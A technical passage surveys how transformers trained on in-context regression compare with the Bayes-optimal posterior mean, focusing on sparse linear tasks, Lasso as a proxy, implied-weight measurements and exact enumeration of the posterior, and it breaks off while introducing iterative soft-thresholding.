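# Transformer in-context predictions under sparse, Fourier and Gaussian-process task priors

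## How a trained transformer is compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor

In-context learning is a trained neural network's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, do this when a prompt lists a few French words with their English translations and the model translates the next one. It is hard to determine how language models do this because nobody can write down the distribution behind their training text. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra observe in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) that natural language has no true posterior to check a prediction against.

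Small regression problems let researchers compare a transformer with the Bayes-optimal predictor. A researcher picks a probability distribution over functions, trains a transformer from scratch on examples of functions drawn from it, and tests the model on new draws. Since the researcher knows the distribution, Bayes' rule determines the best possible prediction for every prompt, and the researcher can measure how far the model's output is from it. On linear functions with Gaussian weights, the usual starting point, trained transformers come very close, but several quite different procedures give the same answer on that problem. Linear functions with sparse weights, Fourier series, decision trees, small neural networks and Gaussian processes (random functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian) distinguish better between procedures. They can also show whether a model's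 preference for simple functions comes from the architecture or from the training distribution.

### The in-context regression set-up

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) laid out the design. For each training prompt, they draw a function $f$ from the task prior, the known distribution over functions. They then draw inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ independently from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, compute the outputs, and arrange the pairs as $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$. Given the first $k$ pairs and a new input $x_{k+1}$, the query, the model has to output $f(x_{k+1})$. The number $k$ is the prompt length. Each prompt has its own function, so the model has to infer it from the pairs in that prompt.

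Training minimises the squared error averaged over all prompt lengths up to a maximum $K$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big(M_\theta(P^k)-f(x_{k+1})\big)^2\right]$$

where $P^k$ stands for the first $k$ pairs followed by the query, and $M_\theta$ for the transformer with weights $\theta$. In a decoder-only transformer each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so a single pass yields the predictions at every prompt length. One trained model therefore gives a whole learning curve.

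The standard model has 12 layers, 8 attention heads, a width of 256 and 9.5 million parameters. Garg and colleagues train it for 500,000 steps on batches of 64 fresh prompts and average its test errors over 1,280 new prompts. For linear functions in 20 dimensions, they speed up training with a curriculum. The first prompts have 11 pairs and use only 5 of the input coordinates, and every 2,000 steps the curriculum adds two pairs and one coordinate, up to 41 pairs and 20 coordinates. *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) extends the comparison to many other priors and by default keeps the same model size, batch size and number of steps. It omits positional encodings, which mark each item's place in the sequence, because without them the model does better on prompts longer than those in training.

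Memorising the training functions cannot explain the model's accuracy. The model is trained on 32 million weight vectors over a full run. Garg and colleagues calculated that even an ideal search for the closest match among these would leave an average error of about 0.2, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. With 40 pairs in the prompt, the trained model's error is below 0.001. It is doing some kind of regression on the examples, but which kind remains an open question.

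### What the training loss rewards

Write $D$ for the $k$ pairs in the prompt. Bayes' rule turns the task prior $p(f)$ into a posterior:

$$p(f\mid D)\;\propto\; p(f)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p(y_i\mid x_i,f)$$

If the outputs carry no noise, the posterior is the prior cut down to the functions that pass through every example, and then rescaled.

Now fix the prompt and the query $x$, and let $m=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid D]$ be the posterior mean: the average of the function's value at the query over all functions consistent with the prompt, weighted by the posterior. For any output $a$ that the model might give,

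$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-a)^2\mid D\big]=\mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big)+(m-a)^2$$

The cross term vanishes because $f(x)-m$ averages to zero under the posterior. The variance does not depend on $a$, and the second term is zero only at $a=m$. The training loss averages this expression over prompts, so a network flexible enough to answer each prompt separately minimizes the loss by outputting the posterior mean for every prompt. Panwar and colleagues derive the target this way, as does *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022). The exact Bayes predictor applies Bayes' rule to the true task prior without approximation and outputs $m$.

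For linear functions $f(x)=w^\top x$, averaging predictions over the posterior gives the same result as averaging the weights first. The best prediction is therefore the posterior-mean weight vector times the query, as *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) states. This holds for any prior on $w$, Gaussian or otherwise.

Some models output a whole probability distribution $q$ over the next value and train on log loss, $-\log q(y)$. Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, rewrite that loss as a divergence. For a fixed prompt and query,

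$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y)\big]=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $p$ is the posterior predictive distribution, meaning the full distribution of the next output given the prompt, and $H(p)$ is its entropy, which no choice of $q$ can change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is never negative and equals zero only when $q=p$. Log loss therefore has the whole posterior predictive distribution as its optimum, where squared error has only that distribution's average. Prior-data fitted networks, transformers trained on data simulated from a prior, rest on this result.

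Both derivations identify the minimum of a loss, but a trained network may not reach it. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), for the network to reach it, some setting of the weights must represent the Bayes solution, and training must find that setting. On noiseless linear problems, Akyürek and colleagues found that one-layer transformers came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared weights, and only models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares. Müller and colleagues found that networks trained on step functions tracked the exact posterior on prompts that were likely under the prior, but moved towards a nearest-neighbour rule as the prompts became less likely. So a match with the Bayes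 predictor is an empirical finding about a particular network and range of prompts.

### Posterior mean, posterior mode and proxy

The posterior mean averages over every function that fits, while the posterior mode is the single function with the highest posterior probability or density. A proxy is a tractable estimator, such as Lasso for sparse weights, that replaces the exact Bayes predictor when the exact average is hard to compute. Many proxies search for one best-fitting weight vector, so they behave more like a mode than a mean.

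Under a Gaussian prior without noise, the posterior mean, the posterior mode and the minimum-norm least-squares solution are the same. Suppose $w\sim\mathcal N(0,I_d)$ and the prompt contains $k<d$ examples, with inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and outputs in a vector $y$. The examples constrain $w$ only through $Xw=y$. Every solution has the form $w=w_0+v$, where $w_0=X^{+}y$ lies in the span of the inputs ($X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse) and $v$ is perpendicular to all of them. By Pythagoras, $\|w\|^2=\|w_0\|^2+\|v\|^2$, so along the set of solutions the prior density $e^{-\|w\|^2/2}$ is a constant times $e^{-\|v\|^2/2}$. This is a Gaussian centred on $v=0$, so its mean and mode are both $w_0$, which is also the shortest weight vector that fits the data.

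For standard normal queries, the expected squared error of the posterior mean equals the trace of the posterior covariance, which here is the identity on the $d-k$ directions orthogonal to the $k$ example inputs. Divided by $d$, the error is $1-k/d$, which falls linearly to zero at $k=d$. With $d=20$, Garg and colleagues' transformer stays close to the least-squares curve throughout, with an error of 0.02 at 20 pairs and 0.0006 at 40.

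The fit is impressive, but it doesn't show which procedure the network uses. A network would produce this curve if it averaged over a posterior, found the most probable weights, or solved least squares without using probabilities. Gradient descent from zero, run to convergence, also ends at $w_0$.

Adding noise makes it a little easier to distinguish the Bayes-optimal predictor from plain least squares. If the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the weights have prior variance $\tau^2$, the posterior mean is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Akyürek and colleagues varied both quantities, and in every case the ridge penalty that best described the transformer was the Bayes-optimal one. Panwar and colleagues make a similar distinction without noise by giving the weights a skewed Gaussian prior with covariance $\Sigma$. The posterior mean then minimises $w^\top\Sigma^{-1}w$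 among the weights that fit the examples, which is no longer the minimum-norm solution, and the transformer's predictions closely match it at all prompt lengths. Both experiments count against the idea that the transformer runs plain least squares whatever its training data. Neither can show whether it predicts with the posterior mean or the posterior mode, because the two are equal for any Gaussian posterior.

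The three estimates can disagree under a prior with a different shape. Suppose exactly one of two weights is nonzero, each is equally likely to be the nonzero one, and its value is drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prompt holds a single example with input $(2,1)$ and output 2, which only the weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ fit. An output of 2 has density 0.121 if the first weight is nonzero and 0.054 if the second is, so Bayes' rule gives the two vectors probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31. The three estimates disagree at the query $(1,-1)$, where the true value is either 1 or −2.

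| Estimate | Weights | Prediction at (1, −1) | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | (0.69, 0.62) | 0.07 | 1.92 |
| Minimum norm | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.40 | 2.03 |
| Posterior mode | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 2.78 |

The posterior mean has the lowest error even though its weight vector, with two nonzero entries, is certainly wrong. A transformer that achieves the minimum squared error should make similarly hedged predictions on short prompts, unlike one that imitates a sparse estimator. Similar gaps occur with nonlinear functions.

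### Error at each prompt length

The basic measurement is the model's mean squared error at each $k$, which Panwar and colleagues write as loss@$k$. This is plotted beside the error of a reference predictor, and how much a match between the two curves proves depends heavily on which predictor is used.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) states as a general identity that a model's risk equals its mean squared distance from the Bayes predictor plus the posterior variance, which is the same for every model. If a model's risk equals that of the exact Bayes predictor, the distance term must be zero, so the two make the same predictions except on prompts too rare to affect the average.

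When a model is compared with a proxy, equal error does not imply equal predictions. In the two-weight example, the mode predicts 1.00, which is 0.93 above the posterior mean. A predictor that answered −0.85 would be equally far below the mean and have the same expected error of 2.78, even though its prediction differs from the mode's by 1.85. Matching error curves therefore show only that the model performs as well as the proxy. If the model performs better than the proxy, it is not computing the proxy, but its distance from the posterior mean is still unknown.

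Squared error also makes a small discrepancy look smaller. At $k=20$ in the Gaussian problem, the Bayes error is zero, so the transformer's squared error of 0.02 is due entirely to its difference from the Bayes predictor. The square root of 0.02 is about 0.14, so the typical discrepancy is about 14% of the typical size of an output. At 40 pairs, the discrepancy falls to about 2%.

Akyürek and colleagues compare two predictors directly by measuring the squared difference between their outputs on the same prompts and queries. When one of them is a proxy for the Bayes-optimal predictor, an error curve cannot replace this comparison.

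### Implied weights

When the functions are linear, one can go further and recover the weight vector behind the model's answers. Akyürek and colleagues introduced the method, and Panwar and colleagues apply it with $2d$ test inputs. They hold the $k$ pairs of a prompt fixed, append each test input in turn as the query, and record the predictions $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_{2d}$. The implied weights are the solution of

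$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\sum_{j=1}^{2d}\big(\hat y_j-w^\top x'_j\big)^2$$

where $x'_j$ are the test inputs. With $d=20$ this means 40 predictions for 20 unknowns. Panwar and colleagues then compute the mean squared difference between $\hat w$ and the true weights, and between $\hat w$ and the weights from each reference estimator.

The method suits this comparison because the exact Bayes prediction is linear in the query under any prior on the weights. If the model has reached the optimum, its implied weights are the posterior-mean weights. If the model's predictions are not linear in the query, the method still returns a weight vector, but Akyürek and colleagues note that this vector describes only the closest linear function. When there are twice as many predictions as unknown weights, the residual error of the fit can reveal this nonlinearity.

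Panwar and colleagues treat implied weights as stronger evidence than loss curves. They are right when the comparison is with a proxy, since two estimators with the same error can have different weights. The gain is smaller when the exact posterior mean is available, because comparing predictions directly then measures the same difference as comparing weights. For two linear predictors with weights $a$ and $b$ and standard normal queries, the expected squared difference in prediction is exactly $\|a-b\|^2$. Weights are still useful in practice because posterior variance no longer blurs the comparison and a reader can inspect single coordinates, for instance to see whether a model trained on sparse problems sets any weights near zero.

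*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) compares two algorithms by the cosine similarity of their errors and of their induced weights. Cosine similarity ignores length, so two weight vectors that point the same way match perfectly even if one is half as long as the other. It can therefore miss differences in shrinkage towards zero, which is a large part of what distinguishes one Bayesian estimator from another.

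Agreement between a transformer and the Bayes-optimal predictor is most informative at intermediate prompt lengths. For priors symmetric about zero, the posterior mean after one or two examples is still close to zero, and so is the minimum-norm solution. Panwar and colleagues suggest that this is why the weights implied by their transformers' predictions are close to the least-squares solution on short prompts, even when the true weights are sparse or sign-valued. Once a noiseless prompt contains $d$ examples, every method that fits them exactly will recover the true weights.

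### What matching predictions leave open

Both measurements compare only outputs, so neither identifies the algorithm inside the network. A match on one prompt distribution also may not hold on another. Garg and colleagues gave noisy prompts to a model trained without noise. Away from $k=20$, it closely tracked plain least squares, although ridge regression is the right predictor for noisy data. It also reproduced the least-squares error peak near $k=20$. The model had learned a predictor for the task prior it was trained on.

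The comparison does not show the posterior itself. A model trained on log loss can be checked more fully than one trained on squared error because it outputs a distribution, but comparing a single summary of that distribution is not enough. Agarwal and colleagues mainly compare entropies, but because different distributions can have the same entropy, they also compute the divergence from the exact posterior predictive distribution on two of their tasks.

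Different priors can give the same posterior mean. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) compare two priors after a single example with input $(1,1)$ and output 1. One prior is Gaussian, and the other is a spike-and-slab prior, which draws each weight from either a narrow distribution around zero or a wide one. Both posteriors have mean $(0.5,0.5)$ and so give the same point prediction at every query, but at $(1,-1)$ the Gaussian prior's predictive distribution has one peak and the spike-and-slab prior's has two. To address this ambiguity, the paper uses predictive Monte Carlo, which repeatedly extends a prompt with outputs sampled from the model's own predictions and fits the weights to each completed sequence. The spread of the fitted weights approximates the posterior implicit in those predictions, provided the model treats the examples as exchangeable,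 at least in the long run.

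## Sparse weight vectors: the exact posterior mean, Lasso and the trained model

A weight vector is sparse when most of its entries are zero. Sparse weights are a good test of whether a transformer computes the posterior mean, which is the Bayes-optimal prediction, because the posterior mean and its usual proxy, Lasso, behave very differently on them. Lasso is least squares with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which drives many weights to zero. In two papers, transformers trained on sparse linear functions had error curves close to Lasso's. Neither paper computed the posterior mean, although the calculation is short for problems of the size they used. The calculation shows that the transformers were still far from the posterior mean on prompts of five to ten examples.

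### The experiments

Garg and colleagues draw a weight vector from a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions, pick three coordinates at random and set the other 17 to zero. The outputs have no noise. The model and training are the same as for dense linear functions, except that during the curriculum the three nonzero coordinates are chosen from those active at that stage. Training begins with five active coordinates, which allow only 10 possible choices of the three nonzero ones, and reaches all 20 after 30,000 of the 500,000 steps.

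The reference predictor is Lasso, fitted afresh to each prompt:

$$\min_w\;\frac{1}{2k}\|y-Xw\|_2^2+\alpha\|w\|_1$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Garg and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 0.0001 and kept 0.01, which gave the lowest error with 10 examples. Panwar and colleagues repeated the experiment and chose $\alpha$ on a separate batch of 1,280 samples. Both papers use one penalty for all prompt lengths, so it is not the best penalty for every $k$.

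Errors are scaled so that always predicting zero scores 1. With five examples, Garg and colleagues' transformer has an error of 0.58, against 0.62 for Lasso. With 10 examples, the errors are 0.09 and 0.08. Minimum-norm least squares, which doesn't use sparsity, has an expected error of $1-k/20$ with $k$ examples, or 0.75 with five and 0.50 with 10. The transformer has clearly learned something about sparsity, and it needs only one forward pass, whereas Lasso needs an iterative solver.

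Panwar and colleagues find the same agreement in the error curves. Their model's implied weights are close to those of least squares on short prompts and approach Lasso's on longer ones. The paper also plots the individual weights for one test function, and there the model picks out the nonzero entries when given more than about 10 examples. That threshold is rough because it comes from a single function.

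Panwar and colleagues write that computing the posterior mean "appears to be intractable" for this prior. They argue that if Lasso's weights are close to the posterior-mean weights, the results are consistent with a transformer that predicts with the posterior mean. They leave checking that condition to future work, but one can check it directly for 20 dimensions and three nonzero weights.

### The posterior mean by enumeration

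The task prior first picks the nonzero set $S$, the three coordinates where the weights are not zero, and then draws the three values from a standard normal distribution. There are only $\binom{20}{3}=1{,}140$ possible sets, all equally likely before the prompt is observed.

Let $X_S$ be the $k\times 3$ matrix that keeps only the columns of $X$ in $S$. If $S$ is the true set, the outputs are $y=X_Sw_S$, a linear function of three independent Gaussian values. They are therefore jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $X_SX_S^\top$. For $k\le 3$ this matrix is invertible with probability one, and Bayes' rule gives

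$$p(S\mid D)=\frac{\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,X_SX_S^\top)}{\sum_{S'}\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,X_{S'}X_{S'}^\top)}$$

The density in the numerator is the marginal likelihood of $S$, the density it assigns to the observed outputs after averaging over the three weight values. Once $S$ is fixed, what remains is the noiseless Gaussian problem in three dimensions, whose posterior mean is the minimum-norm fit $\hat w_S=X_S^{+}y$, with zeros elsewhere. The overall posterior mean averages these fits:

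$$\mathbb E[w\mid D]=\sum_S p(S\mid D)\,\hat w_S$$

*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) derives a formula of the same form for a noise-free prior with two classes, in which the weights have either $d/2$ or $d$ dimensions. The best prediction is again an average of least-squares fits weighted by their posterior probabilities.

Writing out the Gaussian density shows what makes a set probable:

$$p(S\mid D)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{-\|\hat w_S\|^2/2}}{\sqrt{\det(X_SX_S^\top)}}$$

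The numerator is larger for sets that can explain the outputs with small weights. The denominator measures how widely the possible outputs under a set are spread. Large inputs widen that spread, so a set with large inputs assigns less density to any particular output.

With one, two or three examples, every set of three coordinates can fit the prompt exactly. The posterior mean therefore averages over all 1,140 sets and generally has 20 nonzero weights. If the trained model's implied weights were clearly sparse at this stage, that would be evidence against the Bayesian account.

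A fourth example rules out every wrong set. The four outputs form a point in four-dimensional space, and a wrong set can produce only points in a three-dimensional subspace, where the true outputs fall with probability zero. The examples also determine the true set's three weights, so the posterior mean equals the true weight vector and the exact Bayes error is zero from $k=4$ onwards.

The same argument gives a general rule for noise-free problems. Suppose the function belongs to one of several classes, finite in number, each with $p$ free real parameters. With generic inputs, a suitably flexible class can fit any $p$ examples, so $p$ examples aren't enough to rule it out. Only the true class also fits one further example, so recovery takes $p+1$ examples. If there is only one class, $p$ examples are enough, which is why dense linear functions in 20 dimensions need only 20.

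For the first three examples, the exact Bayes error lies between $1-k/3$, the error of a predictor given the true set, and $1-k/20$, the error of the minimum-norm solution. With three examples, that range is 0 to 0.85. The error is probably in the upper part of it, since by a rough estimate the true set has only about 1% of the posterior probability at that point. The exact error then drops to zero at the fourth example.

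For a single prompt, the whole calculation requires solving 1,140 small linear systems, which takes a laptop well under a second. Panwar and colleagues' remark about intractability holds for larger problems, because the number of sets grows roughly as $d^s$, where $s$ is the number of nonzero weights. With 1,000 coordinates and 10 nonzero weights, there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets.

### A worked case with three weights

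The estimates can be far apart, as a smaller problem shows. Suppose $d=3$, exactly one weight is nonzero and drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the prompt contains one example with input $(1,2,0.5)$ and output 1. The only weight vectors with one nonzero entry that fit this example are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,0.5,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$.

With a single nonzero weight at coordinate $j$, the output has standard deviation $|x_j|$. The marginal likelihoods of the three sets are 0.242, 0.176 and 0.108, which give posterior probabilities of 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. The second vector has the smallest weight and hence the highest prior density, but it is not the most probable because its input of 2 spreads the possible outputs twice as widely as an input of 1. This makes the density at the observed output half the prior density of the weight.

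| Estimate | Weights | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | (0.46, 0.17, 0.41) | 0.96 |
| Minimum norm | (0.19, 0.38, 0.10) | 1.17 |
| All zeros | (0, 0, 0) | 1.36 |
| Most probable vector | (1, 0, 0) | 1.44 |
| Smallest absolute sum | (0, 0.5, 0) | 1.45 |

The errors are averages over the posterior and over standard normal queries. On noise-free data, Lasso approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights as its penalty shrinks. That fit puts all the weight on the coordinate with the largest input, because that coordinate needs the smallest weight to match the output.

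After one example, both sparse estimates do worse than always predicting zero. Their expected errors are almost the same, although the expected squared difference between their predictions is 1.25.

Now suppose the true vector is $(1,0,0)$ and a second example has input $(1,1.5,-1)$ and output 1. The other two candidates predict 0.75 and −2, so the exact Bayes predictor discards them and recovers the true vector after two examples, as the rule requires. The smallest-absolute-sum fit is now $(0,0.55,-0.18)$, which gives no weight to the first coordinate, the only one that affects the output. It reproduces both outputs with an absolute sum of 0.73, less than the true vector's 1.

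### Between four and fifteen examples

The same gap appears in 20 dimensions, over a longer range of prompts. For recovery by minimising the sum of absolute weights, Panwar and colleagues quote a bound of

$$2s\ln(d/s)+\tfrac{5}{4}s$$

examples. With $s=3$ and $d=20$ this comes to about 15. The bound is a guarantee, so the method often succeeds earlier, and Garg and colleagues' Lasso is already down to an error of 0.08 with 10 examples. But the exact Bayes predictor needs only four. From $k=4$ to about $k=15$, one method is exactly right and the other has no guarantee of being right.

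These are the prompt lengths that matter for interpreting the transformer, and here its error matches Lasso's. The exact Bayes error is zero, so all of the transformer's error comes from departing from the posterior mean. The typical discrepancy, the square root of that error, is 76% of the typical output size at $k=5$ and 30% at $k=10$. Panwar and colleagues left open whether Lasso is close to the posterior mean. In this range it is not, so a transformer that performs like Lasso is not computing the posterior mean either.

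The implied weights support this reading. From the fourth example, the exact posterior mean is the true weight vector, so the implied weights would be sparse under the exact Bayes predictor. In Panwar and colleagues' plot, they become sparse only above about 10 examples. The paper attributes the resemblance to least squares on short prompts to the posterior mean starting near zero under a symmetric prior, but this explanation can apply only to the first three examples.

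The exact predictor may be unrealistically precise. With four examples it can reject a wrong set over a tiny mismatch that a neural network might not detect. If the three true weights have size one, the part of the outputs that a wrong set cannot fit is a Gaussian vector in $k-3$ dimensions, and the known distribution of its length gives a rough estimate of how closely wrong sets fit. With four examples, on average one of the 1,139 wrong sets fits to within about 0.05% of the typical output size. The corresponding figure is about 2% with five examples and about 20% with 10. Limited precision could therefore explain a large error at $k=4$ and perhaps some of the error at $k=5$, but it is a poor explanation at $k=10$, where nearly all wrong sets miss by a wide margin.

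The training loss does not explain the model's error either. It averages over all prompt lengths up to 40, and from the fourth example on, all of the model's error is avoidable, so reducing that error would lower the loss. Either the 12-layer network cannot represent the exact predictor or training did not find it. Representing Lasso is less of an obstacle, since *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer can approximate it in context.

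A larger network might close the gap. Panwar and colleagues' general claim is that "high-capacity" transformers behave like the Bayesian predictor, by which they informally mean transformers large enough for the task. This makes the claim hard to refute with any one network. But their sparse results come from the standard 12-layer model, and the claim is wrong for that model on medium-length prompts.

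At $k=10$, the root-mean-square errors are 0.30 for the transformer and 0.28 for Lasso. These similar errors do not show that the transformer runs Lasso, because the typical difference between their predictions could still be anywhere from 2% to 58% of the typical output. The implied weights narrow this range on long prompts, but there both predictors are approaching the true weights anyway.

The transformer's slightly lower error at $k=5$ also has two possible explanations. The transformer may be averaging over candidate sets, which would give lower error than picking a single sparse fit, as it does for the posterior mean in the three-weight case. But Garg and colleagues chose the Lasso penalty for its performance at $k=10$, so a penalty tuned for five examples might remove the difference.

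### Lasso as a posterior mode

Lasso has a Bayesian interpretation of its own, which can make it look like a more natural stand-in for the posterior mean than it is. Suppose the outputs carry Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and each weight has a Laplace prior, with density $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}e^{-\lambda|w_i|}$. The negative logarithm of the posterior density is then

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|y-Xw\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1+\text{constant}$$

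Multiplying the negative log posterior by $\sigma^2/k$ gives the Lasso objective with $\alpha=\lambda\sigma^2/k$, so the Lasso solution is the posterior mode under a Laplace prior. Garg and colleagues keep $\alpha$ at 0.01 for all prompt lengths $k$, which means $\lambda\sigma^2$ grows in proportion to $k$. No single choice of prior and noise level therefore makes their Lasso solution the posterior mode at every prompt length.

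More importantly, the Laplace prior differs from the task prior. A draw from a Laplace distribution is never exactly zero, so all 20 weights would typically be nonzero. The zeros in a Lasso solution come from the shape of the penalty. The absolute value has a corner at zero, so moving a weight away from zero adds to the penalty at a fixed rate, and the weight stays at zero unless the fit improves faster than that. A squared penalty is flat at zero, so it doesn't hold weights there.

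The mode is also the wrong summary for squared error. Helgøy and Li (2019), in *A Noise-Robust Fast Sparse Bayesian Learning Model*, note that a fully Bayesian analysis would use the posterior mean or median instead. They add that samples from the Laplace posterior almost never contain exact zeros, so fully Bayesian Lasso does not select variables.

Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2015), in *Bayesian Linear Regression with Sparse Priors*, give good reason to doubt that keeping the Laplace prior and switching from the mode to the mean would repair the proxy. They study a simple case in which each of $n$ weights has one observation with standard normal noise. Lasso with $\lambda$ of order $\sqrt{2\log n}$ recovers a vector with $s$ nonzero entries to within a distance of order $\sqrt{s\log n}$, which is close to the best possible. But when the true vector is zero, the full Laplace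 posterior with the same $\lambda$ puts almost no probability within a distance of order $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ of it. Ignoring constants, these distances are about 5 and 33 for $n=10{,}000$ and $s=3$.

The cause is that $\lambda$ must be large enough to push most weights towards zero, but small enough to allow for the few that are truly nonzero. At the compromise value, the posterior still gives each weight a spread of roughly $1/\lambda$, which is small for one weight but adds up to a distance of about $\sqrt n/\lambda$ over $n$ weights. The mode avoids this because the penalty has a corner at zero. Castillo and colleagues conclude that Lasso performs well because of this geometry, not because of its Bayesian interpretation.

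Their paper also analyses priors that choose the nonzero set first and then the values, as the prior in the transformer experiments does. Under suitable conditions on the inputs and on how strongly the prior favours small sets, the full posterior concentrates around the true vector at rates broadly comparable to Lasso's. It also concentrates on the correct set if the nonzero weights are large enough. These results describe noisy problems as the dimension grows, so they give no error figures for 20 weights and a handful of examples. They show that the way a prior produces sparsity greatly affects the posterior, even when the posterior modes perform well.

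### Noisy outputs

With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the outputs, the enumeration needs one change. The covariance of the outputs under a set $S$ becomes $X_SX_S^\top+\sigma^2I$, so that

$$p(S\mid D)\propto\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,X_SX_S^\top+\sigma^2I),\qquad \hat w_S=X_S^\top(X_SX_S^\top+\sigma^2I)^{-1}y$$

Each fit $\hat w_S$ now comes from ridge regression on the three chosen coordinates, and the posterior mean is still the average of the fits weighted by $p(S\mid D)$. This formula holds for every $k$ because the noise makes the covariance invertible.

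Noise removes the sudden drop at the fourth example because no set has probability exactly zero, and wrong sets lose probability gradually as their mismatches accumulate. In the three-weight case, noise with standard deviation 0.5 changes the posterior probabilities from 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21 to 0.39, 0.28 and 0.34, and the posterior mean becomes $(0.31,0.13,0.34)$. The third coordinate gains probability because noise makes it more plausible that its small input of 0.5 produced an output of 1.

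*Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions* (Kumar, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent formula for a prior in which each coordinate is nonzero independently with its own probability. The posterior is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible nonzero set, with explicit weights. Because there are too many sets to list in large problems, the paper develops an algorithm that samples from the mixture without enumerating them. It runs in polynomial time at any noise level when the inputs are random and the number of examples is at least of the order of k³ times logarithmic factors, where k is the expected number of nonzero weights. Sampling can therefore provide a Bayesian reference for larger problems, but the condition on the number of examples excludes the very short prompts on which the posterior mean and Lasso differ most.

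### Checks against an enumerated posterior

Nobody appears to have published a comparison between a transformer trained on the noise-free sparse task and the task's enumerated posterior mean. Later work has often continued to use Lasso for comparison. For example, *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) trains a transformer to output sparse weight vectors directly, with one part of the network estimating the sizes of the weights and another gating each coordinate. It compares the results with Lasso at several levels of sparsity.

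*LinearPFN* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing test. It trains a prior-data fitted network with 31.5 million parameters on simulated datasets of 20 to 2,000 rows with 2 to 30 predictors. The outcomes depend on a sparse selection of the predictors and their pairwise products, plus noise. A spike-and-slab prior either sets each weight to exactly zero or draws it from a Gaussian. Under this prior, the posterior has a closed form for every set of nonzero weights, so the researchers can enumerate the sets and check the network against the exact answer for up to five predictors. With 10 predictors, there would already be about $3.6\times10^{16}$ sets.

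LinearPFN's training also supervises the weights more directly than that of Garg and colleagues' transformer. In a single pass, LinearPFN outputs a predictive distribution for new outcomes, the posterior probability that each weight is nonzero, and the posterior-mean weights. Schiekiera and colleagues train each output with its own loss, and the targets include the true nonzero set and true weights of every simulated dataset. Garg and colleagues' model is trained only to predict the function's values and must learn from them that only some weights are nonzero. The two problems also differ in noise, inputs and typical number of examples. Accurate posterior probabilities from LinearPFN would therefore not show that a transformer trained only to predict function values can find the right three coordinates after four examples.

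The direct test would take little compute. For each test prompt, one would compute the posterior mean as an average over 1,140 fits and measure its squared distance from the transformer's implied weights. Prompts with one to three examples would be the most useful, because the posterior mean there is neither sparse nor equal to the true weights. The published error figures start at five examples, so they don't show how closely the model follows the posterior mean on these shorter prompts.

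## What algorithm a transformer can run on sparse problems

Transformers have Lasso-like error on sparse prompts, but this does not establish which algorithm they run. Researchers have proved that a transformer with suitable weights can run a Lasso solver, but they have much less evidence about which weights training finds or what happens inside trained models.

### Iterative soft-thresholding

The standard simple solver for Lasso is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). It starts with all weights at zero and repeats two operations:

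$$u=w^{(t)}-\frac{\eta}{k}X^\top\big(Xw^{(t)}-y\big),\qquad w^{(t+1)}=S_{\eta\alpha}(u)$$

The first is a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the squared error. The second is soft-thresholding, which acts on each weight separately:

$$S_\theta(u)=\mathrm{sign}(u)\,\max(|u|-\theta,\,0)$$

Soft thresholding moves each weight towards zero by $\theta$ and sets any weight with magnitude below $\theta$ to zero. The threshold is $\theta = \eta\alpha$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ is the Lasso penalty. If the step size is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/k$, the iterations converge to the Lasso solution.

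In the three-weight case from the previous section, the prompt has one example with input $(1,2,0.5)$ and output 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\eta=1/5.25$, the threshold is 0.095.

| Step | After the gradient step | After shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.190, 0.381, 0.095) | (0.095, 0.286, 0) |
| 2 | (0.159, 0.413, 0.032) | (0.063, 0.317, 0) |
| 3 | (0.121, 0.432, 0.029) | (0.026, 0.337, 0) |
| 4 | (0.083, 0.451, 0.029) | (0, 0.356, 0) |

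The first gradient step reaches the minimum-norm fit. Shrinkage then sets the third weight to zero immediately and the first weight to zero after four steps, and the second weight settles at 0.375.

### One step in one transformer layer

The gradient is a sum over the examples in the prompt:

$$\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(w^\top x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

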